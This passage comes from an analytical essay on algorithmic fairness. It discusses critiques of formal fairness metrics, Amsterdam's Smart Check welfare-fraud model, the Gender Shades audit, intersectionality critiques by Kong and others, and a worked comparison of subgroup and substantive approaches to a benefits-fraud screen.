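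For the portability trap, they advise developers to check a method's assumptions against the new setting and to publish its intended uses and limits. They cite several proposals for such documentation, including standard summaries for datasets and models that Timnit Gebru, co-author of the Gender Shades audit, helped to write. The Public Safety Assessment uses another partial remedy. It calculates risk scores with the same formula everywhere, but each jurisdiction decides how to turn them into recommendations, based on its resources and how much risk it will accept. As a result, a fairness test of one county's recommendations provides little evidence about another's.

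Neither remedy settles how much of the surrounding world to include. Judges respond to voters, for example. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election, and that their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. A designer who had carefully modelled these judges in a year without a competitive election would have mispredicted their decisions just before one. Prosecutors, police and bus timetables also affect who is detained or misses court.

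Selbst and colleagues concede that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction, and suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element. This suggestion is manageable but gives no guidance on which social element to choose. De Troya and colleagues add that context keeps changing and that people disagree about what is relevant, so it matters who draws the boundary. A vendor has an interest in drawing it around the software alone.

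One sensible approach is to set the boundary according to the claim being made. A vendor who claims only that a score has equal error rates can test that in the data frame. A county that claims its bail decisions are fair has to examine those decisions by judge and by combinations of race and sex, and check again after a change in the law or an election. It can do this without a theory of how judges think, just as the Wisconsin trial measured what judges did with and without the score.

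That helps only once a tool is in use. A county deciding whether to adopt one has to predict how its judges will respond, and may have only another county's experience to guide it. A small pilot with random assignment, like the one in Dane County, would provide local evidence, but it would probably include too few Black women for the county to learn much about them.

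## The formalism, ripple effect and solutionism traps

A pilot can show a county how its judges respond to a risk score, but the county still has to decide which result would be fair. The formalism trap, named by Selbst and colleagues, is expecting a mathematical definition to settle that question. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the people and institutions around it. The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must involve a tool.

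### What a formula leaves out

The formalism trap rests on two claims. The first, which few people in the field would dispute, is that mathematics cannot determine which of several conflicting definitions of fairness to use. A needless interview does far less harm than a needless detention, so perhaps a hiring tool should equalise wrongful rejections and a bail tool should equalise false alarms. (The paper's sentence about hiring swaps the names of the two kinds of error, but its reasoning supports this reading.) Both choices depend on the consequences of a prediction, which a theorem about the prediction cannot establish.

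The second claim is that no formula may be an adequate description of fairness, because fairness has three features that formulas drop:

- It is procedural. An employer who dismisses a worker because of her race breaks the law, but may lawfully dismiss the same worker for another reason. The outcome is identical.
- It is contextual. People draw distinctions all the time, and the philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that only the cultural context determines which ones are wrong.
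- It is contestable. Courts, legislatures and campaigners keep changing what counts as discrimination. Engineers who fix one definition in code take a side, often out of public view.

This second claim is too broad. Some formal tests examine procedure, including the paired-résumé test, which checks whether a name changes a score. Statutes and guidelines also fix definitions. Officials chose the number in the four-fifths guideline, and people can argue about it because it is written down. Contestability is a good objection to definitions that are secret or hard to change, but not all formal definitions are. Selbst and colleagues partly accept this, suggesting that a bail tool could be contestable if defence lawyers had a formal way to challenge its scores.

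### Declaring the problem solved

The more worrying point in "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" is about what happens once people accept a formula. It draws on work by the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker on how technologies settle into a standard form. At first, different groups want different things from a new technology, and designers produce competing versions. The competition ends when the groups that matter regard the problem as solved, which Pinch and Bijker call closure. In rhetorical closure, those groups describe the problem as solved and move on, sometimes by redefining it to fit a solution they already have.

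Fair-ML work can replace the question "does this system treat people fairly?" with "does this model satisfy the metric?", which an engineer can answer without seeing the system in use. The people affected by the system usually have little say in this change.

For example, the hiring company pymetrics described its system in 2019 as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on statistical parity alone, according to *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020). Bommasani and colleagues later found significant disparities for Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions they could test. Pymetrics might have been able to defend a narrower claim about which models had passed which test.

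### Replies in defence of formal methods

Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, agree that technology cannot solve injustice but think that formal work can still help people fight it. They regard fairness metrics mainly as diagnostics. They also see a benefit in the explicitness that critics dislike. A judge can talk loosely about "risk", but a tool's designer has to pick an outcome to predict, and a defence lawyer can challenge that explicit choice. Many bail tools, for example, predict missed hearings, which groups people who flee with people who had no transport or mixed up the date.

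Being explicit about a shared goal can also reveal that it is two goals. Suppose a city can subsidise only one of two households. The subsidy would cut the first household's risk of eviction from 60% to 55% and the second's from 30% to 10%. The city should help the second household if it wants to prevent as many evictions as possible, but the first if it wants to reduce the greatest risk anyone faces. Abebe's earlier research on income shocks found that two such objectives can rank households in exactly opposite orders.

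Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that designers may make these choices in private, or choose whatever outcome their data happen to record. They also warn that a diagnostic can become a target (Goodhart's law). For example, some employers enforce the four-fifths rule strictly while neglecting other kinds of discrimination. This is close to rhetorical closure, so the two sides disagree more about whether formal work is worthwhile than about the danger.

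In a different defence of algorithms, which compares them with people, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. A manager may lie about why he rejected someone, or may not know. With an algorithm, investigators can change one feature of an application, run it again and see whether the result changes. They can also inspect the data that went into the algorithm and the outcome it was built to predict, where Kleinberg and colleagues expect human bias to enter.

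This works only if the law makes companies keep all of that material and let others examine it. Without such rules, Kleinberg and colleagues warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Their argument also only partly covers decisions that people make with a tool's advice. Records can show which recommendations a Kentucky judge overrode, but not the judge's reasons.

Human decisions can be measured as well as algorithmic ones. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a single approach for both, which flags decisions that favour one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the intent. Someone still has to define "similarly qualified", and the formalism trap applies to that definition too.

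### Measuring the distance from an ideal

Fazelpour and Lipton draw a separate criticism from political philosophy. Ideal theory describes a perfectly just world and treats any departure from it as an injustice to remove. They argue that most fair-ML researchers do this on a small scale, choosing an ideal such as equal selection rates, measuring the gap and adjusting the model until the gap shrinks. Selbst and colleagues focus on the setting in which a tool is used, while Fazelpour and Lipton ask how the gap arose and who is responsible for closing it.

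Some injustices create no gap between groups, as when a judge denies parole to everyone, including prisoners who deserve release. Closing a gap without knowing its cause can also harm the people it is meant to help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment on admissions data from a computer science graduate programme, in which a method had to equalise admission rates for men and women without considering gender. It did so by favouring applicants in subfields popular with women, such as human-computer interaction, and penalising applicants, including women, in male-dominated ones such as machine learning.

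They also reinterpret the impossibility result as showing that one decision-maker cannot remove every disparity at once, not that fairness is impossible. An employer or court controls its own predictions, but not the history that gave two groups different base rates. If unequal schooling causes part of a gap in hiring, a metric can measure the gap, but it doesn't determine how much of it the employer should correct.

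These objections are convincing against using a metric as a target, but much less convincing against measuring. Fazelpour and Lipton call many of the metrics useful diagnostics. They go too far in adding that blindly optimising metrics is as likely to do harm as to reduce it, since a few examples cannot establish how often either happens.

### How a tool changes its surroundings

One of the ripple effects Selbst and colleagues describe is what the computer scientist Rob Kling called "reinforcement politics", in which existing groups use a new technology to defend or extend their power. When two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, for example, radiologists and technicians extended an existing struggle to the question of who could run the machines and interpret the images. Judges and court staff could similarly use a risk score against each other in a dispute.

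Reactivity means people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it, as when borrowers learn to game credit scores. Part of the COMPAS score came from a questionnaire that asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested. A defendant who guesses the purpose has a reason to answer "none". If the developers built the tool on honest answers, false ones will make its predictions wrong, and no test on the original data could reveal the error. Selbst and colleagues offer this as a plausible case, not an observed one.

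A tool can also shift an institution's goals towards whatever the tool measures. Criminal law recognises at least seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A sentencing score estimates only how likely someone is to reoffend, which mainly serves one purpose, keeping dangerous people in custody. Judges who see that number in every case may come to give the other purposes less weight. The people in charge can also change a tool's purpose. A county might adopt a score to release more defendants, and a new government might later use it to detain more.

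Most of this evidence comes from other technologies, so it shows which effects to look for rather than how often they occur. Judges' decisions in Kentucky provide better evidence, because the racial gap in them widened after the state began giving judges recommendations. Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies to catch such effects before a tool goes into full use.

### When not to build

A team that starts with a model and gradually adds context never asks whether it should have built the model. Selbst and colleagues identify two situations in which it probably should not build one. In the first, people still disagree about what fairness requires, or their views are changing, so a model would lock in one answer too early. In the second, the setting is too complex to model or depends on things nobody can measure. Rough approximations may then do as much harm as good, and when the stakes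 are high, they advise studying the likely effects first.

Abebe and colleagues give an example of the second situation. The American immigration agency ICE planned to use software to predict whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society. Computing researchers told the agency that no method could measure this trait reliably, and ICE later dropped the plan.

The first condition would rule out too much if taken literally, because people disagree about fairness in nearly every important decision. Leaving a decision to officials does not avoid the dispute, because each official applies some view of fairness, usually without stating it. The advice makes more sense as a call to compare alternatives. Selbst and colleagues want designers to weigh a bail tool against current human practice and against policies that need no prediction, such as releasing nearly everyone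 charged with a non-violent crime.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Another algorithm had contributed to a scandal in which the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the cabinet resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam's investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes unannounced, and they find no wrongdoing in more than half of the new applications they investigate, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

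The city used a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations and scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and previous benefits, but not on gender, nationality or age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version that show how much depends on the definition of fairness:

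| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against foreigners, and the last suggests a bias against Dutch citizens. The city chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. But these figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others needed investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, those with nothing to investigate would have faced a 26% risk of being flagged if Dutch and 35% if not.

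In a trial run without consequences for applicants, the first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those of Western nationality and less to those of non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among applicants who had not needed investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and suspicious applications. The gap by nationality nearly vanished, but the gap between men and women remained, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew. The share of flags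 that were wrong also became more unequal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The impossibility result rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the old process, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Most of the biases reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than foreigners. It also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often.

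In a different account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts may be compatible on bias. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. The margin of error on that 3.3-point gap would be about 3.6 points either way. That gap could be due to chance, so the city could not honestly call the model fair or unfair.

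The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half of the applicants in the training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but nobody has explained why the biases reversed. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model replaced the caseworkers' initial screening during the pilot, which left no current human decisions for comparison. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, however, a person also reviewed each application.

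Nobody reported results for combinations of attributes. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. The figures Lighthouse Reports received also covered only single attributes. Since 1,600 applications were barely enough to compare men with women, they could not have shown whether the model was fair to migrant women.

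In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. On the *Researchworthiness* page of the national Algorithm Register, the city lists the model as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than before on almost all sensitive characteristics.

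### What Smart Check proves

The case supports much of the critique. The model passed its chosen fairness test, which encouraged the team to go ahead, but it then seemed to fail the same test on new applicants. In March 2022 the city's Participation Council, which included benefit recipients, called for an end to the project. It objected that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Officials removed some variables, including age, and continued.

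Better error rates would not have answered the council's objection. In 2020 a court in The Hague had stopped SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, as *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts. The court found that the law behind SyRI did not balance fraud detection fairly against privacy, a problem that equal error rates would not have removed either.

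But the testing of Smart Check also succeeded, because the pilot exposed the model's faults before the city adopted it permanently, and officials acted on them. The project produced evidence about the caseworkers that the city might not have collected otherwise, much as Kleinberg and colleagues would predict. The case also supports their demand for record-keeping, because the city could not fully reproduce its own results when Lighthouse Reports asked it to rerun them.

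Stopping the model did not make the process fair, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often, as the model had in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council replied that her group had always considered the old system discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs and its distrust of claimants. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied, which would still use technology, but for a different purpose.

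The failed project shows that testing a model on old data is not enough, though a single failure with a badly set threshold and a small pilot cannot show that a fair model is impossible. The pilot also subjected wrongly flagged applicants to real investigations. Where a system is already in use, auditors can study its past decisions instead of running a pilot. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) does this for a public employment agency, using five years of records to look for disparities at each stage of recruitment. Auditors can therefore measure well beyond the model, as Selbst and colleagues ask.

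### The five questions applied to Gender Shades

Selbst and colleagues suggest taking the traps in reverse order, so that designers ask whether to build something before asking how. Their questions are meant for people proposing a technical solution. Gender Shades tested other people's products, but it influenced what companies built next, so the questions are still useful.

**Is a technical solution appropriate in the first place?** The audit did not require an answer, since anyone can measure a product's errors without wanting the product to exist. But reporting error rates encourages companies to lower them, which may be the wrong remedy for gender classification, with its two fixed labels. An organisation that needs to know someone's gender can usually ask. The case for the software is better when nobody can ask and no individual is affected, as when researchers estimate how much screen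 time films give women. Even then, a classifier that mistakes darker-skinned women for men would undercount them. Microsoft eventually withdrew its classifier, though the error rates alone would not have required it to.

The same question arises for face recognition. Abebe and colleagues credit Nabil Hassein as the first to point out publicly that making the technology equally accurate for all races is a different project from restricting police use of it. Hassein argues that a flawless system could make oppressive policing more effective. Someone who opposes face recognition only because it makes mistakes has no argument left once a company fixes them.

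Gender Shades did not change its surroundings in a predictable way. The companies improved the products that the audit had measured, and the findings helped campaigners win limits on face recognition. But demands for more diverse data also raised problems of consent. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million annotated photographs intended to make face recognition fairer. The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, under licences that allowed reuse. NBC News then found photographers who did not know that IBM was using their pictures, and a licence from the photographer does not mean that the person pictured has consented.

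Later that year, the New York Daily News reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google's Pixel 4 phone had sought out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and paid them in $5 gift cards. Some workers said their managers had told them to conceal what they were recording. Google said it wanted the phone's face unlock to work for people of all skin tones, and it suspended the collection.

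Buolamwini and Gebru did not ask for any of this, and nobody can say how much of it their audit caused. The connection is closer for IBM, which they had named, than for Google. Both cases are ripple effects of a reasonable demand. Companies had too few images of darker faces, so they took more from people who had little chance to refuse. The people harmed included some whom better accuracy was supposed to help.

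The Gender Shades audit hardly needed to capture the full meaning of fairness. The gaps it found were so large that they would count as defects under almost any definition, so the choice of metric mattered little. A more serious weakness is its use of only two gender labels, which Buolamwini and Gebru themselves criticised, because this treats a contested category as settled.

Gender Shades suits only a narrow purpose. Its error rates are for gender classification, but many people cited them in arguments about police face recognition.

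Gender Shades examined only the label that each product returned, not the people who act on it. It did not examine who bought the products or what happened to a woman when the software classified her as a man, so it could not measure the resulting harm.

These answers would count against a tool that claimed to be fair, but the critique mostly doesn't apply to Gender Shades, which certified nothing as fair. One good test can show that a product works much worse for darker-skinned women, but showing that the product is fair would require knowing how people use it. Face++'s much lower error rate for darker-skinned women in the repeat audit is therefore good evidence that the company repaired that fault, but not proof that the product is fair.

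## The objection that equal metrics across subgroups miss structural injustice

A system can make equally few mistakes about every intersectional group and still serve an institution that treats some of those groups badly. For this reason, some scholars argue that equal results across subgroups are not enough for intersectional fairness. The philosopher Youjin Kong makes this case most fully in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022). She raises three objections to the view that an algorithm is intersectionally fair if some statistical measure, such as the approval rate, is roughly equal across all combinations of the protected attributes. She attributes this parity view to Kearns and colleagues and to Foulds and colleagues, among others.

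### Attributes and systems

Her first argument runs as follows:

1. Intersectionality is mainly about how systems of oppression, such as racism and sexism, work together.
2. The parity view looks only at combinations of attributes, such as "Black" and "woman".
3. Black women are worse off because of how society treats people with those attributes, not because of the attributes themselves.
4. Equalising a number across combinations can therefore leave the cause in place, and it draws attention away from that cause.

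Kong applies this to the Gender Shades results. A common explanation for the errors is that the training data contained few Black women, but she asks why it contained so few. Perhaps the low-paid online workers who collect such pictures unconsciously think of a typical human as white or male. Engineering teams with few Black women may then fail to notice the gap, and workers who could lose access to the platform for ignoring instructions cannot safely object. None of these people has to intend harm. The political theorist Iris Marion Young called such oppression structural because it results from ordinary people following ordinary rules.

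This explanation is plausible, but Kong offers it as a possibility, and parts of it don't fit the case well. The two older benchmarks that Buolamwini and Gebru examined seem to have become skewed in other ways, and a shortage of training images may explain only some of the errors. Claims about structural causes need evidence just as much as claims about skin tone or hair.

The conclusion also combines two claims, that parity can leave a cause of injustice in place and that measuring parity distracts people from that cause. The first is clearly true, but the second is about how people behave, and Gender Shades is a counterexample to it. *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame* (Vethman, Smit and colleagues, 2025) shares much of Kong's view but says the Gender Shades error rates served as a signal, because they showed that racism and sexism had become embedded in image data and products.

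Kong's own evidence of structural injustice is mostly comparisons between groups. In a 2018 survey, Black people made up 1.1% of people with American PhDs in philosophy, compared with 8.8% of people with doctorates in any subject. In 2017, lenders rejected 18.4% of Black mortgage applicants and 8.8% of white ones. Without such figures, it would be hard to show that individual stories form a pattern.

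### What researchers do with the word

In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) examined how AI research uses intersectionality. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", took 75 relevant results and narrowed them to 30 papers from AI venues. They coded each paper for six themes that the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge find in intersectional scholarship. Each theme had three or four questions, such as whether the paper mentions power. They counted a paper as engaging with a theme if it addressed at least one of that theme's questions, even implicitly.

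| Theme | Example of what counted | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Considering combinations of social categories | 97% |
| Social inequality | Acknowledging what the work implies for inequality | 83% |
| Social justice | Stating justice as a motivation | 83% |
| Relationality | Discussing how groups or structures relate | 60% |
| Social context | Stating the researchers' own social context | 57% |
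| Power | Mentioning power | 53% |

This standard was easy to meet, yet 14 of the 30 papers did not meet it for power. When Ovalle and colleagues required answers to three questions, the share of papers that met the standard for relationality fell from 60% to 7%.

They say that most of the papers reduced intersectionality to subgroup fairness, and elsewhere that researchers do so "overwhelmingly", but they give no percentage. In one of their examples, a team made its intersectional variable by combining the "ethnic" and "marital status" columns of a dataset.

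The sample is too small and too selective to represent all of fair-ML, and it includes Kong's article and several other critiques. Three people coded 11 of the papers and agreed on 83% of their judgements, but only one person coded some of the others. Papers that cited intersectional scholarship were more likely to discuss power than those that did not (64% against 25%), but the 25% is two papers out of eight, so the difference could be due to chance.

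Critics also disagree about Gender Shades. Ovalle and colleagues classify it as a study of intersecting subgroups, not of intersectionality, while Vethman and colleagues praise it for starting from the social context.

Without rejecting subgroup metrics, Ovalle and colleagues ask researchers to explain how their reading of intersectional scholarship shaped their methods, to learn from the communities that AI harms, and not to treat a legal test as proof of fairness. They also want peer reviewers to check that papers cite the scholarship properly. Better citation would give Black feminist scholars due credit, but it would not by itself change how a system treats people.

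Their most useful advice is to state the social assumptions behind a statistical method. They criticise Foulds and colleagues for using data on groups such as white women and Black men to estimate results for Black women without discussing what this assumes about Black women's lives. The assumption is also statistically risky, as Face++'s unexpectedly high error rate for darker-skinned women illustrates.

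### Choosing the groups

Kong's second objection is a dilemma. She imagines a company whose hiring algorithm learned from 25 years of records to prefer white men to Asian women. The company could equalise selection rates by race and sex. But suppose Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees had done well at the company, while those with US citizenship and West Coast degrees had done badly. Should the company protect the second group too?

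If every difference between people counts, the groups keep dividing until each contains one person. The demand would then be that every individual have the same chance of a job, which would no longer have anything to do with racism or sexism.

If the company stops dividing earlier, it has to choose which groups matter. Kearns and colleagues stop at groups that are simple to describe and large enough to measure. Kong objects that a group may be small in the data because of the oppression it suffers. She considers leaving such a group out another form of fairness gerrymandering, since the system again looks fair only because of which groups someone chose to check.

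Kong is right that sample size has nothing to do with who deserves protection. An auditor without enough data on a group should report that the system is untested for that group, not that it passed. She also says that any choice of groups is open to the charge of being arbitrary, but there can still be a good answer to that charge.

Auditors can use history and stakes to decide which groups to check. In Kong's example, the company hardly ever promoted Asian women, and many left. If other employers treat them similarly, they face the same obstacle wherever they apply. A poor record for West Coast graduates at one company may be a coincidence, and it harms them little if other employers are glad to hire them. If evidence emerged that many employers turned them away, auditors should check that group too.

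Kong also considers using only the attributes that the law protects, but objects that the law can lag behind, as it did on sexual orientation and gender identity. That is a good reason to treat the legal list as a minimum. She concludes that deciding which groups are relevant is a political matter, which is true, but political choices can have better or worse reasons. She makes such a choice herself when she discusses Black women in philosophy without dividing them by class or disability.

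In *Intersectional Feminist Theory as a Non-Ideal Theory*, Kong (2022) defends intersectionality against the charge that it leads to endless subdivision. She argues that the charge depends on treating identities as fixed and simply added together, so that each new one splits the group again. But what it means to be Asian American, for example, changes with circumstances such as the hostility during the COVID-19 pandemic or solidarity with Black feminists. Endless subdivision could therefore be a problem for metrics, which need datasets with fixed labels, but not for the theory. This defense doesn't much help auditors, who still have to put each person in some category when they test a system.

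A category can also be missing. Operators of some airport body scanners have to select "male" or "female" for each passenger. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and trans, describes being likely to set off the alarm either way. Kong points out that nobody can equalise false alarms for nonbinary people using records that don't identify them as nonbinary.

However, testers can supply the missing category themselves, as Scheuerman and colleagues did when they tested gender classifiers against people's own gender labels. Kong's objection is more convincing about the remedy, since a scanner that did not need the two buttons would be better than one that raised false alarms equally often for everyone.

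### When equal rates are not enough

The third objection is that parity is too narrow an idea of fairness. Kong gives the example of a philosophy PhD programme with 30 white male and 3 Black female applicants. If it admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman. Kong argues that these equal rates are still unfair, because the field's culture has discouraged Black women from applying. She suggests admitting two or even all three of the Black women.

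The example shows a general limit of statistical parity. Equal selection rates reproduce the make-up of the applicant pool, so Black women are 9% of both the applicants and those admitted. If the programme has 11 places and admits all three Black women, they make up 27% of the class, and the white men's chance of admission falls from 33% to 27%.

Whether that is fairer depends on one's view of affirmative action, a question that intersectionality does not settle. It also faces a legal obstacle in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, distinguishes affirmative action from removing features that cause bias in an algorithm, which it classifies as ordinary non-discrimination. The programme could therefore drop an admissions criterion that needlessly disadvantages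 Black women and try to attract more of them as applicants.

Kong also argues, following Young, that justice is not only about who gets what. The researcher Safiya Noble found that a Google search for "black girls" returned mostly pornographic sites. The results were degrading, even though they didn't deny anyone a job or a loan. Counting the pornographic results and comparing them with those for "white girls" would not explain why they were an insult. Metrics are still relevant here, and Kong herself calls a more even distribution desirable. She objects only to treating it as the whole of fairness.

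She therefore distinguishes weak fairness, which means removing bias from an algorithm after someone has found it, from strong fairness, which means using algorithms to challenge oppression and make society fairer. For a tool that predicts reoffending, weak fairness might require equal error rates. Strong fairness depends on whether the tool's purpose is to keep people in jail longer or to help them avoid the poverty and addiction that could lead them back to crime.

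Strong fairness is the more important goal, but Kong offers questions to guide researchers and no test of whether a system achieves it. Weak fairness at least has a clear test that a system can fail. One county might abolish its risk score while another uses the score to allocate housing support. Both could claim strong fairness, and the definition does not help anyone judge which did better.

### Advantage as the unexamined standard

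Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, adds that fairness research focuses on disadvantage and rarely asks how others came to be advantaged. Suppose a firm promotes 50% of men and 30% of women because it favours people who have never taken a career break. If the firm treats 50% as normal and 30% as the problem, it may coach women to avoid breaks and never ask whether an unbroken career makes anyone better at the job.

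Hoffmann traces this habit to antidiscrimination law, but the law does allow some scrutiny of the standard itself, since the business-necessity step of a disparate-impact case requires the defendant to justify it. A metric alone can show which group does best, but not whether that group deserves to.

Hoffmann also observes that equal error rates can produce unequal harm. A wrongly flagged person with money and free time is more likely to be able to contest the decision than someone without them.

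### What the alternatives ask people to do

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, calls the usual approach to algorithmic fairness "formal" because it examines a single decision in isolation. To show the limits of this approach, he imagines a risk tool that never makes a mistake. With the base rates Chouldechova used for Broward County, the tool would label 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants high-risk. Its error rates would be zero for both groups, and its labels equally reliable. But if judges detained everyone it flagged, they would detain Black defendants at a higher rate. Green argues that discrimination created the conditions behind the higher rate, so detention would punish Black communities for having suffered that discrimination.

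His alternative, substantive fairness, has two parts. The relational response reduces the social disparities that feed into a decision. The structural response reduces the harm that the decision does to the people it goes against. In university admissions, the first would mean better schools for Black children, and the second would mean more ways to live comfortably without a degree.

Green says this escapes the impossibility result. The theorem still holds but can matter much less. The relational response narrows the gap in false positive rates by bringing base rates closer together, and the structural response makes each false positive less harmful. For example, with false positive rates of 45% and 28%, cutting the difference between the penalties from a year to a week would reduce the average extra penalty for Black defendants who would not have reoffended from about two months to about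 a day.

Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, combine Green's approach with feminist theory in ten desiderata, which they describe as minimal requirements and not a checklist:

| Aim | Desiderata |
|---|---|
| Examine basic assumptions | Question whether the decision process is neutral; state the designers' own social position; name oppression instead of speaking only of "bias" |
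| Look beyond protected subgroups | Question what the categories mean; do not rank forms of oppression |
| Study the system around the software | Map who holds power; expect small changes to affect groups differently; match the purpose to the context and the effects; examine privilege as well as disadvantage |
| Use the potential for change | Look for ways that algorithms can advance justice |

Mirsch and colleagues accept that the right decision is sometimes not to deploy a system, particularly when the harm comes mainly from conditions the system cannot change. They also concede that their approach is often complex and costly and still needs feasibility studies.

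Some of the desiderata are hard to reconcile in practice. Mirsch and colleagues tell teams not to rank oppressions, but also to start with the people whom existing assessments most exclude. They explain that starting with a group does not make its oppression more fundamental. But a team that can conduct only one round of interviews still has to decide whose problems to study first.

Vethman and colleagues tried to make such advice practical. They found 268 papers that mentioned intersectionality at two AI ethics conferences, selected 63 that took the broader approach, and sorted 206 recommendations from them into five themes:

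- Bring in other disciplines before settling the technical details.
- Write down the team's own position in society and keep a record of disagreements.
- Pay affected communities for their time and share control of the process with them.
- Work out who benefits from the system, who may suffer from it and who has a say.
- Ask whether AI is suitable for the problem at all, which they call the "zero question", and supplement numbers with interviews.

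They discussed drafts with 27 people at a Dutch research institute. Some participants said that funding can make an AI solution a goal in itself, so a developer may have little power to ask the zero question. Others feared doing the work badly and wanted a more structured procedure. One asked how to check all of the many intersections.

The participants had volunteered and all worked at the same institute, so they were probably more sympathetic than most developers. Vethman and colleagues also did not test whether teams that follow the advice build fairer systems, and Mirsch and colleagues offer no such test either. Critics of metrics need a way to tell whether their alternative has worked, and a specific case makes it easier to see what that could be.

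### A benefits-fraud screen under both approaches

Suppose 10,000 people in a city claim benefits correctly, 1,000 of them migrant women. The city uses software to select claims for fraud investigation and stops payments for six weeks while it investigates. The software wrongly flags 200 of the migrant women (20%) and 900 of the other 9,000 people (10%).

A team following the subgroup approach would find the gap and retrain the software until it wrongly flagged 11% of each group, or 110 migrant women and 990 others. The total number of wrong flags would stay at 1,100, and the software would pass the test.

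But suppose people can get their payments back within days if they quickly send the right documents. Of those wrongly flagged, 80% of the others manage this but only 40% of the migrant women, many of whom struggle with the official letters. The table shows how many people with correct claims would go six weeks without income:

| | Migrant women | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | 120 (12.0%) | 180 (2.0%) |
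| After equalising wrong flags | 66 (6.6%) | 198 (2.2%) |
| Either version, if payments continue | 0 | 0 |

Equalising the flags nearly halves the number of migrant women who lose their income, but they are still three times as likely to lose it as everyone else, for the reason Hoffmann gives. A team following the substantive approach would ask claimants what a wrong flag does to them, and would probably learn that the lost income matters most. The city could then keep paying claimants until it had proof of fraud.

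Continuing payments would cost money. If the software correctly flags 400 people who each receive €250 a week, six more weeks of payments would cost €600,000, some of which the city might recover. If the city kept the original software, migrant women would also still face needless investigations, and perhaps home visits, twice as often as other people, a problem that only the metric reveals. The city should therefore both continue payments and equalise the flags.

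The two approaches would also lead to different decisions elsewhere:

| Situation | Subgroup approach | Substantive approach |
|---|---|---|
| Migrant women misreport income more often | Accept a higher base rate and choose a metric | Find out whether the form is confusing, and rewrite or translate it |
| Too few disabled migrant women to test | Report that the result is uncertain | Also interview them and let them complain as a group |
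| The city checks only benefit claims | Compare claimants with one another | Also ask whether better-off people, such as those filing tax returns, face similar scrutiny |
| The software passes its fairness test | Use it | Use it only if it does better than random checks or clearer forms |

Nothing prevents a team that uses metrics from doing everything in the last column, but passing the test gives it no reason to.

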